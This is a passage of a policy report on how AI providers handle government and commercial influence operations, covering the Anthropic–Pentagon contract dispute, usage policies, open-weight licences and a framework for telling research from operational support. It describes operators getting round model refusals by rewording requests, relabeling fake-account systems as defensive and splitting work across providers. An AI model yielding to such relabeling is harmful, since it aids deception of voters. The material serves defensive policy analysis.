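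At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its exceptions. If it refused, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as dangerous and the second treated it as essential. He argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a complete picture of any American's life, and that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. He didn't mention influence operations.

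On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The designation is aimed at foreign saboteurs, and the government had never before applied it to an American company.

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes terms that allow use for “all lawful purposes” and lists the company's three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on 2 March that forbids intentional surveillance of Americans.

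Tillipman argues that Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly over who would interpret the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's contract defines most limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets first. OpenAI replies that it runs the models in its own cloud, keeps full control of its safeguards, and has security-cleared staff involved.

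OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI lab. Under Hegseth's memo, later contracts for AI services should allow any lawful use, whichever company signs them. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar rule that would stop AI systems from refusing government requests because of a supplier's own policies.

### Two courts, two answers

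Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic again in August, finding that the administration had unlawfully punished it for its views. According to SiliconANGLE, Lin wrote that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed “sweeping penalties” based mainly on Anthropic's criticism.

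The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable, rejected the claim of retaliation, and accepted Hegseth's concern that “overly constrained AI models” might shut down during an important operation.

Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can go on excluding Anthropic.

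The case concerned surveillance and weapons, but the majority's reasoning could extend to persuasion. A model that refuses to pose as a nurse in Manila might also stop working in the middle of an approved operation. A provider that refuses covert influence work could therefore risk the same designation, though no court has ruled on this.

### What the contracts say about influence

In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, including to detect covert influence campaigns, but explicitly kept the ban on disinformation campaigns for them. By March 2026, Anthropic was describing autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance as its "only concerns" in the dispute.

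| Text | Foreign influence operations |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's government exceptions, June 2024 | Disinformation campaigns forbidden |
| Claude Gov's special terms, from March 2025 | Unclear; the court's description mentions only surveillance and weapons |
| Anthropic's position in the 2026 dispute | Unmentioned, so permitted if lawful |
| OpenAI's published terms, March 2026 | Unmentioned, so permitted if lawful |

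Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation*, disagreed about whether a company with only two red lines must be willing to give up everything else. Those who doubted this said that a red line marks what a company will never concede, which doesn't mean it welcomes the rest, and that Anthropic's published exceptions still banned disinformation. The other side answered that those exceptions were only an example, so other agreements might differ.

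The court's account supports the first side on the offered contract, because Anthropic accepted “all lawful uses” with two exceptions. The 2024 text is also an unreliable guide to later practice. The same list of bans covered malicious cyber operations, yet Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov. But Anthropic never signed the 2026 contract, and none of this shows that it wanted Claude to write propaganda. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still allows separate terms for government customers.

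OpenAI's terms exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement. This exclusion probably wouldn't cover psychological operations by SOCOM, which is a military command and not an intelligence agency. OpenAI could still block such work through its safeguards. Tillipman asks whether the contract or the safeguards would prevail if the safeguards blocked something the contract allowed, which is unclear from the published excerpts.

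The limits on surveillance in OpenAI's terms mainly protect Americans. SOCOM wants software that can look into people who discredit its messages. The terms would forbid deliberately tracking the American university researchers who helped expose the 2022 accounts, but offer no similar protection to a Colombian fact-checker who traced Entorno Diario to its sponsor.

### Supplying one's own government

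The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, a lawyer there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it can't keep “a private veto over lawful operations” once it is part of military systems. He reasons that voters can replace a president but not a chief executive, and that a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department making the same argument for control by the commander-in-chief.

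This argument is weaker for clandestine influence than for most military decisions, because voters can't judge an operation they don't know about. Americans learned about the vaccine campaign from reporters after it was over. Members of Congress may hear more in secret briefings, but they can't easily discuss it with the public. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to set the limits on military AI, which would answer the objection to company vetoes without letting the Pentagon define its own powers through contracts.

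Even so, a provider has good grounds for refusing to help with deception. The harm falls on foreigners who have no vote in the United States. One European in the LessWrong discussion feared a campaign to make Europeans accept an American takeover of Greenland. A rule against fake personas would also leave military strategy to the military, since it would apply to every customer and the Pentagon would know about it before buying. Anthropic similarly distinguishes restricting broad areas of use from interfering in operational decisions. A company that bans Russian operators for running fake accounts would also find its threat reports harder to defend if it helped American operators do the same.

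A provider's refusal might not prevent the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to expect at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, “We'll do whatever you want”. The military could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. In either case, the refusal would keep the provider's model out of the operation but do little to protect the people targeted.

William Marcellino of RAND argues that the United States needs large-scale AI influence tools because China and Russia already use them. “Countering those campaigns likely requires AI at-scale responses,” he told The Intercept. A small unit of soldiers can't answer thousands of automated accounts by hand. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that offensive and defensive uses are closely linked, so a system bought to counter propaganda could also spread it.

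Marcellino's case is most convincing where the audience is an enemy force. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, said he wouldn't be very concerned if foreign soldiers were led to expect a raid on Wednesday by helicopter instead of Tuesday by boat. SOCOM's request goes much further, covering critics of its messages and models of whole societies. Matching China and Russia is also less urgent than it sounds, because most of their documented AI campaigns had few readers. A large automated response could draw attention to claims that hardly anyone had seen.

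Brooking objects on practical grounds. He says that past American efforts to suppress dissent abroad have not worked well, that they can backfire when Americans find out, and that AI tends to make such campaigns “stupider, not more effective”. Exposure can also harm honest communication. The exposure of the Sinovac campaign gave people in Asia a reason to distrust the next American warning about a vaccine, even if it is true.

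Researchers and reporters traced who paid for the new sites, as others had uncovered the 2022 accounts and the vaccine campaign. A planner could argue that the damage depends on getting caught, since almost none of the readers DiResta found had worked out who the sponsor was. But the 2022 personas risked exposure for almost no audience, and adverts reached far more people without fake personas. For the American military, such personas therefore look like a poor choice even on practical grounds. Nobody has measured how many readers the new sites would lose by naming their military sponsor, as the first sites did in 2008.

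## What providers' usage policies say about influence operations

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid ordinary customers to run fake personas like the Pentagon-linked ones that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022, but both leave themselves free to make exceptions for governments. Anthropic's rewritten usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's took effect on 20 November.

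Neither policy uses the phrase "influence operation", though both companies define it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* defines it as coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. OpenAI stresses that the people behind a covert operation hide who they are or what they want. Neither definition covers a government that argues its case honestly and under its own name, although "influence operation" usually includes open campaigns.

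### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) handles most of the subject in two short phrases, while Anthropic's policy has a whole section on deceptive campaigns.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden origin | Bans fake personas, outlets and organisations, and concealed sponsorship | Bans “deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation” |
| False content | Bans “deceptive or misleading information” about people, groups, events or laws | Covered by the ban on deceit |
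| Political persuasion | Allowed if it is honest about its facts and its source | Bans “political campaigning”, lobbying and election interference |
| Profiling | Bans files on people made to harass, surveil or harm them | Bans “social scoring, profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes” |
| Military use | Bans weapons work and battlefield management, but not military customers | Requires “review and approval” for national security purposes |
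| Exceptions | Disclosed parody, satire and fiction; special contracts for governments | Case by case, for specific partners |

According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company already banned fake accounts and invented news sites, but the rules were spread across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It combined them after finding that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of these accounts and sites. The new section covers both commercial and political deception, so Anthropic can close an account without first working out whether a client's motive was money or ideology.

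Several of the new clauses closely match known cases. One forbids spreading content through supposedly independent sites, as the French agency LKM did with about 70 sites. Another forbids planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on, as NewsGuard accuses the Pravda network of doing. Anthropic also bans building or selling tools for deceptive campaigns, so a firm that uses Claude to write software for running fake accounts breaks the rules even if none of those accounts has posted yet.

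Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 also focuses on deception. It forbids impersonating people or presenting AI-generated material as human work in order to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

### Content, conduct, user and purpose

Some of these rules forbid types of content, such as false medical advice, and others forbid conduct, such as hiding who sent a message. A rule can also exclude certain users or purposes.

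Suppose a US Army psychological operations unit asks a model for 20 comments in Tagalog about a real collision between a Chinese coast guard ship and a Filipino fishing boat. Every statement in the comments will be true, but the unit plans to post them under the names of invented fishermen to persuade Philippine senators to approve an American base.

| Type of rule | Example | May the model write the comments? | What would change the answer |
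|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Anthropic's ban on misleading information about events | Yes, the collision happened | Inventing the collision |
| Conduct | Anthropic's ban on fake personas | No | Posting under the Army's own name |
| User | Anthropic's ban on access from unsupported countries | Yes, the unit is American | The same request from a unit in Beijing |
| Purpose | OpenAI's rule on national security work | Only with OpenAI's approval | A purpose unrelated to national security |

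Rules about content are the easiest to apply to a single prompt, but they miss operations that use true statements. For example, nearly all the facts on Entorno Diario, the American-funded site about China's role in Latin America, were correct. Operators use VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around rules about users. Rules about purpose work only if users reveal their purpose, as Iranian officials did, so they would miss more careful operators.

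Conduct rules fit documented influence operations best, because nearly all of those operations hid their source. But these rules are harder to enforce, because the deception usually happens on a social network that the provider doesn't control. Entorno Diario would be hard to judge even if all the facts were known. It discloses that the US government pays for it but doesn't mention the military, and Anthropic's ban on concealing sponsorship doesn't specify how much a sponsor has to disclose.

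Purpose rules can also block honest people. If a real fishermen's union asked for the same comments to post under its own name, Anthropic's policy would allow it, but OpenAI's, read literally, would not, because it bans any use for lobbying. The ban appears in a passage about manipulating and deceiving people, so OpenAI may enforce it only against deceptive lobbying, though its wording doesn't limit it that way.

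Anthropic once had a similar rule. Its June 2024 policy forbade lobbying and promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users found this hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 the company therefore banned only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters.

The 2026 policy loosened the last of these. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found that it no longer bans “personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data”. Judging by the persuasion experiments, this change probably matters more for choosing whom to approach than for wording messages. Anthropic still forbids tracking people's online activity without their consent, which limits how a campaign can build its profiles.

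### Acting on suspicion

Rijo also noticed a change in how Anthropic enforces its rules. The 2025 policy let the company act if it learned that a customer had broken the rules. Now it can act when it only suspects a violation, and it can issue a warning or limit an account instead of closing it. Influence operations seldom leave proof on the provider's side, so the lower threshold makes it easier to stop one early. The lower threshold also makes mistakes more likely, because someone who studies propaganda may send many of the same prompts as someone who produces it.

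Anthropic lets some customers apply for looser automatic safeguards, but the two programmes it names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The usage policy's section on deceptive campaigns contains no exception for research, although its section on surveillance allows for journalism, content moderation and authorised security research. The policy therefore gives less explicit protection to a researcher who wants fake posts to train a detector than to one who analyses how real posts spread.

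To test how well its models follow its election rules, Anthropic used 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time. These results are more relevant to an operator who openly asks for election lies than to one who asks for a translation and hides its purpose.

### What governments can negotiate

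Anthropic's 2024 usage policy exceptions let selected agencies use its models to look for covert influence campaigns, but not to run disinformation campaigns. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of Anthropic's risk framework, so the terms for its more capable later models may differ.

A broader clause has no such limit. Anthropic says, in the same words in June 2024 and November 2026, that its contracts may “tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities” if Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't exempt any rule from tailoring, so a government contract could in principle relax the ban on fake personas.

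In March 2026, LessWrong users argued over whether Anthropic's two red lines left room for disinformation. The sceptics said that other agreements might differ from the 2024 exceptions, and the tailoring clause does permit such differences. That is not evidence that Anthropic has signed an agreement that allows disinformation.

OpenAI reaches a similar position through different rules. Its usage policy lets it approve otherwise forbidden uses for a specific partner, and its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* sets limits on that approval. OpenAI won't support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgement, or uses that evade the law or official oversight. The principles don't mention influence or psychological operations. None of the three limits would clearly rule out a network of fake personas in Manila if the defence secretary had lawfully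 approved it and Congress had been briefed.

OpenAI also declines to draw its line between offence and defence, arguing that the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. It plans to build up precedents from individual decisions, much like case law. But it promises to share them only inside the company, so the public may never learn how it ruled on a request for personas.

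### Weights, resellers and contractors

The licence is the only usage policy that comes with downloaded weights, and many licences contain no terms about influence. A model's licence still matters after the company releases a newer model, because people can keep using the old copy.

| Model and release | Licence | Limits on influence or military use |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | None |
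| xAI's Grok-1, March 2024 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Meta's own | Bans military use, espionage and disinformation |
| Most Qwen2.5 models, September 2024 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Bans military use and false information meant to harm others |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | MIT | None |

If the Chinese police user's reports were true, the teams that tried using DeepSeek-R1 and most versions of Qwen2.5 against dissidents did not break the models' licences. Stricter terms might not have stopped them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at PLA-linked institutes had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work, which Meta's terms forbade. Days later Meta announced an exception to those terms for US defence agencies and their contractors.

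Resold access is a problem for hosted models too. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that misrepresent which product a customer is using. That seems to cover Moonshot's silent forwarding of its users' requests to Claude, but Anthropic had to discover this before it could apply the rule. Since 20 November OpenAI has required its approval for any service that gives others direct access to its models. Approved services, such as gateways that pass prompts to several models, must look into suspected misuse themselves, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), but this helps only with resellers that ask for approval.

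A company doesn't need approval just because it builds a model into its own product. A contractor could therefore sell an "audience engagement" program that runs on ChatGPT without that review, though the ban on deceit would still apply. Anthropic's policy also covers the end users of products that contain Claude, but those users may never have read it. The provider can see the prompts but may not know which ministry is paying the contractor.

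### Do strict rules only move the work?

Critics of strict rules can point out that operators can turn to other models. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, and Mali's surveillance platform ended up running on local models. GPT-3 was good enough for DC Weekly, and anyone who only wants a large quantity of text of that quality can now produce it without an American company's model.

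Yet some operators, including the Chinese police user and the recruiter in Syria, choose American services and risk exposure by doing so. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the updates Russian operatives wrote for their bosses revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

Nobody knows how common each choice is, because threat reports don't cover operators who have switched to local models. A better test would follow campaigns after a ban and measure whether they posted less, made more language mistakes or stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic have published few studies of this kind.

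The claim that rules only move the work is still too strong. A refusal barely hinders an operator who wants 50 insults in English, but it probably hinders one who needs several days of convincing conversation in Syrian Arabic more. A ban also stops the provider from observing the operator. Watching an account for longer could reveal the rest of a network, but the model would go on helping to find vulnerable people in the meantime. That would be hard to justify for the recruitment in Syria, though a short delay to gather information might be justified for a few cartoons with no readers.

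## Separating defensive research from operational support

The operators of the Malaysian platform in Anthropic's September 2026 report presented it as defensive software for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. Anthropic found that they had used Claude to build a system with about a thousand fake X accounts, a fake news site and profiles of voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

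### What the Malaysian platform did

The operators loaded the system with census data, election results and millions of voter records, which they used to target tensions over race, religion and royalty. Each fake account had a period of ordinary-looking activity before it joined a campaign. The news site, Malaysia Pulse, ran rewritten versions of real Malaysian reporting under invented bylines. It also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets without naming the outlets. The operators produced dossiers accusing an opposition politician and several civil society groups of misconduct. Claude's own research found nothing to support the allegations.

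A genuine counter-disinformation team might want some of the same tools. An election commission could map false claims about polling stations by constituency, and a researcher could collect state media articles that other sites had republished. Calling a project "defensive" therefore doesn't establish that it is. Anyone can make that claim, and it can be half true, since a firm can sell monitoring to one client and fake accounts to another. But a team that only studies disinformation doesn't need a control that sets how many artificial views a politician should receive.

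Claude noticed some of this, recognising one dossier as material for political defamation and objecting to language that suggested a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building. At least some of the refusals therefore depended on how the operators described the work.

Publishing the case did not reveal who had paid for the operation. Anthropic linked the platform to the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which rejects the accusation. According to 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026), Anthropic found no evidence that Malaysia's prime minister, his party or the government had ordered the operation. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reports that Malaysia's communications regulator, from which the operators had sought a contract, also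 denied any involvement.

A deputy minister told parliament on 23 November that the same regulator's inquiry into AI political influence had stalled because Anthropic had not replied (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*).

### Six tests

A provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on the customer's description. The six tests below are this report's synthesis of the documented cases, research ethics and cybersecurity practice, not any company's policy.

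| Test | Suggests research | Suggests operational support | The Malaysian platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Volunteers or archived posts | The public or a named person | Malaysian voters |
| Origin | Authors and funders are named | The source is hidden or invented | Fake users and reporters |
| Delivery | Output stays in a dataset, laboratory or exercise | Output goes to a live account, outlet or inbox | X and a news site |
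| Machinery | Tools for reading and sorting | Tools for running accounts and tracking their effect | Dashboards for both |
| Accountability | A named person answers for the work, and an outside body can stop it | Nobody answers for it | Customer unknown |
| Volume | What the study needs | As much as possible | A request for a million artificial views |

Hiding the source from real people who haven't agreed to take part is enough for a refusal, whoever signs the request. So is looking for ways to pressure a named critic. Adding up the answers instead would let an operation offset its fake accounts with good paperwork. In the remaining cases, accountability and volume help decide which conditions to set.

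The emphasis on consent comes from research ethics. The Common Rule, the set of US federal rules for research on people, normally requires researchers to get informed consent. A review board can waive this requirement only under strict conditions, including that the risk is minimal and that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

Ethics review doesn't always prevent deception. In April 2025 the moderators of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. It was real research with accountable authors, but it would fail the tests on audience, origin and delivery, so a provider should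 have refused to write the comments.

Another model comes from cybersecurity, where professionals distinguish testing from attack mainly by authorisation because the techniques are often identical. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network with the client's written permission, on agreed systems and dates. Running the same commands without permission would usually be a crime.

The comparison is limited because a company can authorise an attack on its own network, but nobody can authorise one on an electorate's opinions, which nobody owns. Volunteers can agree to a persuasion experiment, and a social media company can agree to a test of its defences, but a ministry can't consent to deception on behalf of its own citizens, let alone those of another country.

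### Ten requests

| Request | Answer | Reason or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Translate Chinese military articles on cognitive domain operations | Allow | The articles are public and the translation targets nobody |
| Sort 50,000 known propaganda posts by theme | Allow | This describes an existing campaign; ranking the people who shared the posts would be a different request |
| Write synthetic propaganda to train a detector | Allow with conditions | Label every sample, fix the number, store them privately and connect them to no live account |
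| Write false reports for a closed wargame | Allow | The players know they are in an exercise, and the reports stay there |
| Test persuasive messages on volunteers | Allow with conditions | Get ethics approval and consent, and correct any false claims afterwards |
| Write a ministry's warnings about a false story it expects | Allow with conditions | Name the ministry on every message and have someone check the facts |
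| Write a military's messages to a foreign public under its own name | Allow with conditions | Show the military sponsor where readers will see it, and name an official who answers for accuracy |
| Build fake accounts to test a platform's defences | Refuse unless the platform agrees in writing | Without permission, this is the same work an operator needs |
| Create personas to infiltrate a private group | Refuse | The members are real and haven't agreed to the deception |
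| Compile the personal weaknesses of a government's critics | Refuse | The file names its targets and is useful mainly for pressuring them |

A request for synthetic propaganda is hard to judge because text written to train a detector can look just like text written for an influence operation. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance vendor. The user had Claude sort social media posts by their authors' location, demographic group and politics, and write posts for personas on both sides of Iranian politics.

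Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts and thinks the vendor was building a stock to deploy later. But it also describes the accounts' handles as part of a "synthetic training corpus", and it doesn't believe anyone had used the accounts operationally. The posts alone could have come from defensive research or from an operational project. But an earlier brochure from the vendor had offered fake accounts for infiltrating private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, which made the operational explanation more likely. A provider can reduce this ambiguity by asking, before the work starts, which detector the samples will train and who will delete them.

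Participants also need protection from a persuasive model's false claims. In the largest persuasion experiment, about a fifth of the models' claims were inaccurate. A study that leaves participants with false beliefs about vaccines or a ballot measure has harmed them, even if they consented. Researchers should therefore tell participants which claims were wrong, and a provider can ask to see their plan for doing so.

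The ministry's warnings are an example of prebunking, which means warning people about a false story or manipulative technique before they encounter it. If a ministry expects forged notices about a change in voting hours, it can publish the real hours and describe the forgery. The condition that the sender be named matters because governments also call propaganda clarification, as Iran does with its "explanatory jihad". An official name doesn't make a message true, but it lets citizens know who is responsible if it is false. If the same ministry asked for warnings about an opposition party's "lies" a week before an election, the request would need much closer scrutiny.

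Open messaging abroad is still an influence operation in the broad sense, and some providers may not want to support it. The table lists it as allowed because people in the target country can discount a message when they know who sent it. Entorno Diario, the American-funded news site, would not qualify because it doesn't mention the military.

Refusing to create any persona for infiltration also blocks some legitimate investigations, because journalists and police sometimes expose criminals by joining closed groups under false names. A general-purpose provider can seldom check whether an editor or a judge has approved such work, or whether the group is a gang or a church. The provider can still help investigators translate and organise messages they obtained lawfully.

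### Why an accurate filter flags mostly innocent people

Most customers never make requests like the last four, which makes operators hard to find automatically. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 500 of which run influence operations. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the operators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 475 operators and about 100,000 other accounts.

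The share of flagged accounts that belong to operators is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of all accounts that belong to operators, *s* is the share of operators the filter catches, and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly flags. With *p* = 0.00005, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01, the result is about 0.47 per cent. The filter therefore flags about 210 innocent people for each operator it catches.

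Further checks exclude nearly all non-operators while keeping most operators. In the table, an account-level check keeps 90 per cent of the operators and 2 per cent of the others. A human investigation of those who remain then keeps 95 per cent of the operators and 1 per cent of the others.

| Stage | Operators | Other users | Operators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 500 | 9,999,500 | 0.005% |
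| Flagged by the filter | 475 | 99,995 | 0.5% |
| Kept after the account-level check | 428 | 2,000 | 18% |
| Kept after human investigation | 406 | 20 | 95% |

The figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. But even with 5,000 operators instead of 500, more than 95 per cent of the accounts the filter flagged would still be innocent. Known cases are also rare. In 2024 Anthropic reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the previous year, including warnings. That count leaves out everyone Anthropic missed, so it can't establish the true rate.

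The table is too optimistic because it treats the checks' errors as independent. A researcher who studies propaganda may look suspicious at every check. Suppose 5,000 of the accounts belong to such researchers, the filter flags 60 per cent of them, and the account-level check wrongly keeps half of those. That leaves 1,500 researchers awaiting investigation, compared with 428 operators, so researchers who study propaganda would be the people most likely to face a wrongful ban.

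### Reviewing accounts and hearing appeals

A flag should therefore trigger a review rather than a ban. Reviewers can look across an account's sessions for signs of an operation, such as standing instructions to deceive, requests for the same batch of posts every morning, or software that controls many social media profiles. They can also look for signs of research, such as a labelled dataset or a draft paper.

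If a human investigator needs two hours per account, the 2,428 accounts left after the automatic account-level check would take about 4,900 hours, or nearly three people working for a year. Without that check, investigators would have to look into everyone the filter flagged, which would take more than a hundred people working for a year.

During a review, the provider could block only the risky function. A researcher could then keep translating articles while an investigator asked about the synthetic posts. But if a user seems to be recruiting informants, as in Syria, the provider should stop that work immediately and correct any mistake later.

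Review depends on logs, which create their own risks. A researcher's prompts may contain interviews with dissidents or the names of people who shared propaganda. If the provider keeps these logs for years, a government or a hacker could try to get them. One compromise is to delete most content quickly but keep a record of each decision, including which test the account failed, what evidence the reviewer relied on and who approved the ban. Verified researchers could keep a fuller log of their outputs on their own systems for an ethics board to inspect.

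The Malaysian inquiry shows why a provider should also decide in advance how to answer official requests. Malaysia has a legitimate interest in finding out who targeted its voters, but the operators had hoped to sell to the same regulator that was asking for information. A provider in that position could ask for a court order or an independent investigator before handing over personal data. The parliamentary reports don't explain why Anthropic had not replied, so the delay isn't evidence that it had concerns about the regulator.

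An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. The user needs to know which rule they allegedly broke and what evidence could clear them, such as an ethics approval or a published dataset. The provider doesn't need to reveal how it detected the account. Operators will appeal too, and some will learn from the answers, but a general explanation limits what they learn.

The right to appeal a ban doesn't help someone who is named in a threat report but never held the banned account. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*, a Turkish company accused of election manipulation says Anthropic confused it with another business that has a similar name. Anthropic claims there are "clear links" between the activity and the company. If the company is right, it may never have had the account and would have nothing to appeal. Providers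 that publish names need a separate way to hear such complaints and correct their reports.

### Verified access for researchers

Researchers on influence operations could partly copy OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April the company expanded it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also introduced a model that refused fewer legitimate security requests and could help examine compiled software for malicious code.

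Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. But OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* requires even verified users to follow its usage policies, and it forbids stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

Identity checks would do even less to separate influence research from operations, because an advertising agency that runs fake news sites can be a registered business with real directors. A useful programme would approve projects as well as people. A team building a detector might state in its application how many samples it needs, in which languages, where it will store them and when it will delete them. The approval would expire with the project and would not cover requests for live accounts.

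Platform regulation also offers a precedent for having an outside body vet researchers. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers who want certain data from very large platforms apply to a national regulator. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what their project needs. In 2024 a group led by the researcher Shayne Longpre similarly proposed that AI companies protect good-faith safety research from account suspensions and legal threats, with independent bodies helping to decide who qualifies.

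Either system would be easier for universities to use than for small investigative groups. Groups such as All Eyes On Wagner could apply through a university or press organisation that vouches for them. Exiles who investigate their own governments may need the sponsor to keep their names from the provider, because a leaked list of verified researchers would be valuable to those governments.

For the riskiest work, the provider can run the tests itself with outside experts. Anthropic has done this for elections with Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Together they chose which policy areas and possible misuses to test. This keeps dangerous output in a closed setting, but the company still decides which questions outsiders can ask about its product.

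### Objections to the distinction

Critics can argue that there is no real line between defence and operations because of dual use. Krewson wants NATO to be able “not just to defend but to contest”. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI regards cyber tools as inherently dual-use and therefore wants access to depend on who is using them.

The objection is right that knowledge and tools from defensive research can also support operations. For example, a detector that scores posts for signs of coordination could also help an operator choose the posts least likely to attract attention. No rule about research can remove that overlap, although researchers can restrict access to their most sensitive tools. But research and operations still differ in how they deliver text, even when the same model wrote it, because a dataset on a university server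 deceives nobody until someone posts its contents under the names of invented citizens.

The complaint that vetting favours the United States and its allies is harder to answer. An American company can confirm a job at Stanford with a phone call but may have no reliable way to check a small group in Mali, and Anthropic offers no ordinary access in China or Iran. Chinese scholars who study American influence operations have a legitimate subject, since the Pentagon's covert campaigns are documented, but they would probably not qualify.

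Outside vetting and published approval figures by country would reduce this bias but not eliminate it. The tests are neutral: a provider applying them would refuse to help soldiers pose as fishermen in Manila, whether the soldiers worked for Beijing or Washington. But if a government contract can override that refusal, the critics are right, because the rule then binds only governments without one.

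Refusals also hinder defenders. A small election office may have one analyst and a week to prepare for many false stories, and it can't wait a month for approval. After the Malaysian case, an official of the Malaysian Chinese Association's youth wing asked why a private company had found the operation before the country's authorities did. Authorities that want to do better will need tools that read and sort large amounts of hostile material. The scheme allows most of that work immediately. It imposes conditions mainly when someone wants new propaganda or plans to address the public, and wargame material needs no special permission.

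Some defenders will still lose out. They can generate synthetic samples with an open-weight model, but a detector trained only on those samples may miss posts written by ChatGPT or Claude. This is a good reason for providers to offer verified access quickly and to let applicants generate a small number of samples while their full applications are pending.

Operators will also relabel their requests, as the Malaysian platform's builders did. Tests based on vocabulary would miss these requests, and operators asked for their purpose would give a false one. Reviewers can instead check what the software does, since "audience resilience software" that runs a thousand invented people is still a system of fake accounts. A provider that keeps records of refusals can also recognise the same request when an operator resubmits it in politer language. Reviewers should treat a reworded request as a reason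 to investigate, not as proof of misuse, since honest users also rephrase requests after a mistaken refusal.

The tests offer much less protection against an operator who plans offline and splits the work among several companies' models, because each provider would see only requests that the table allows.
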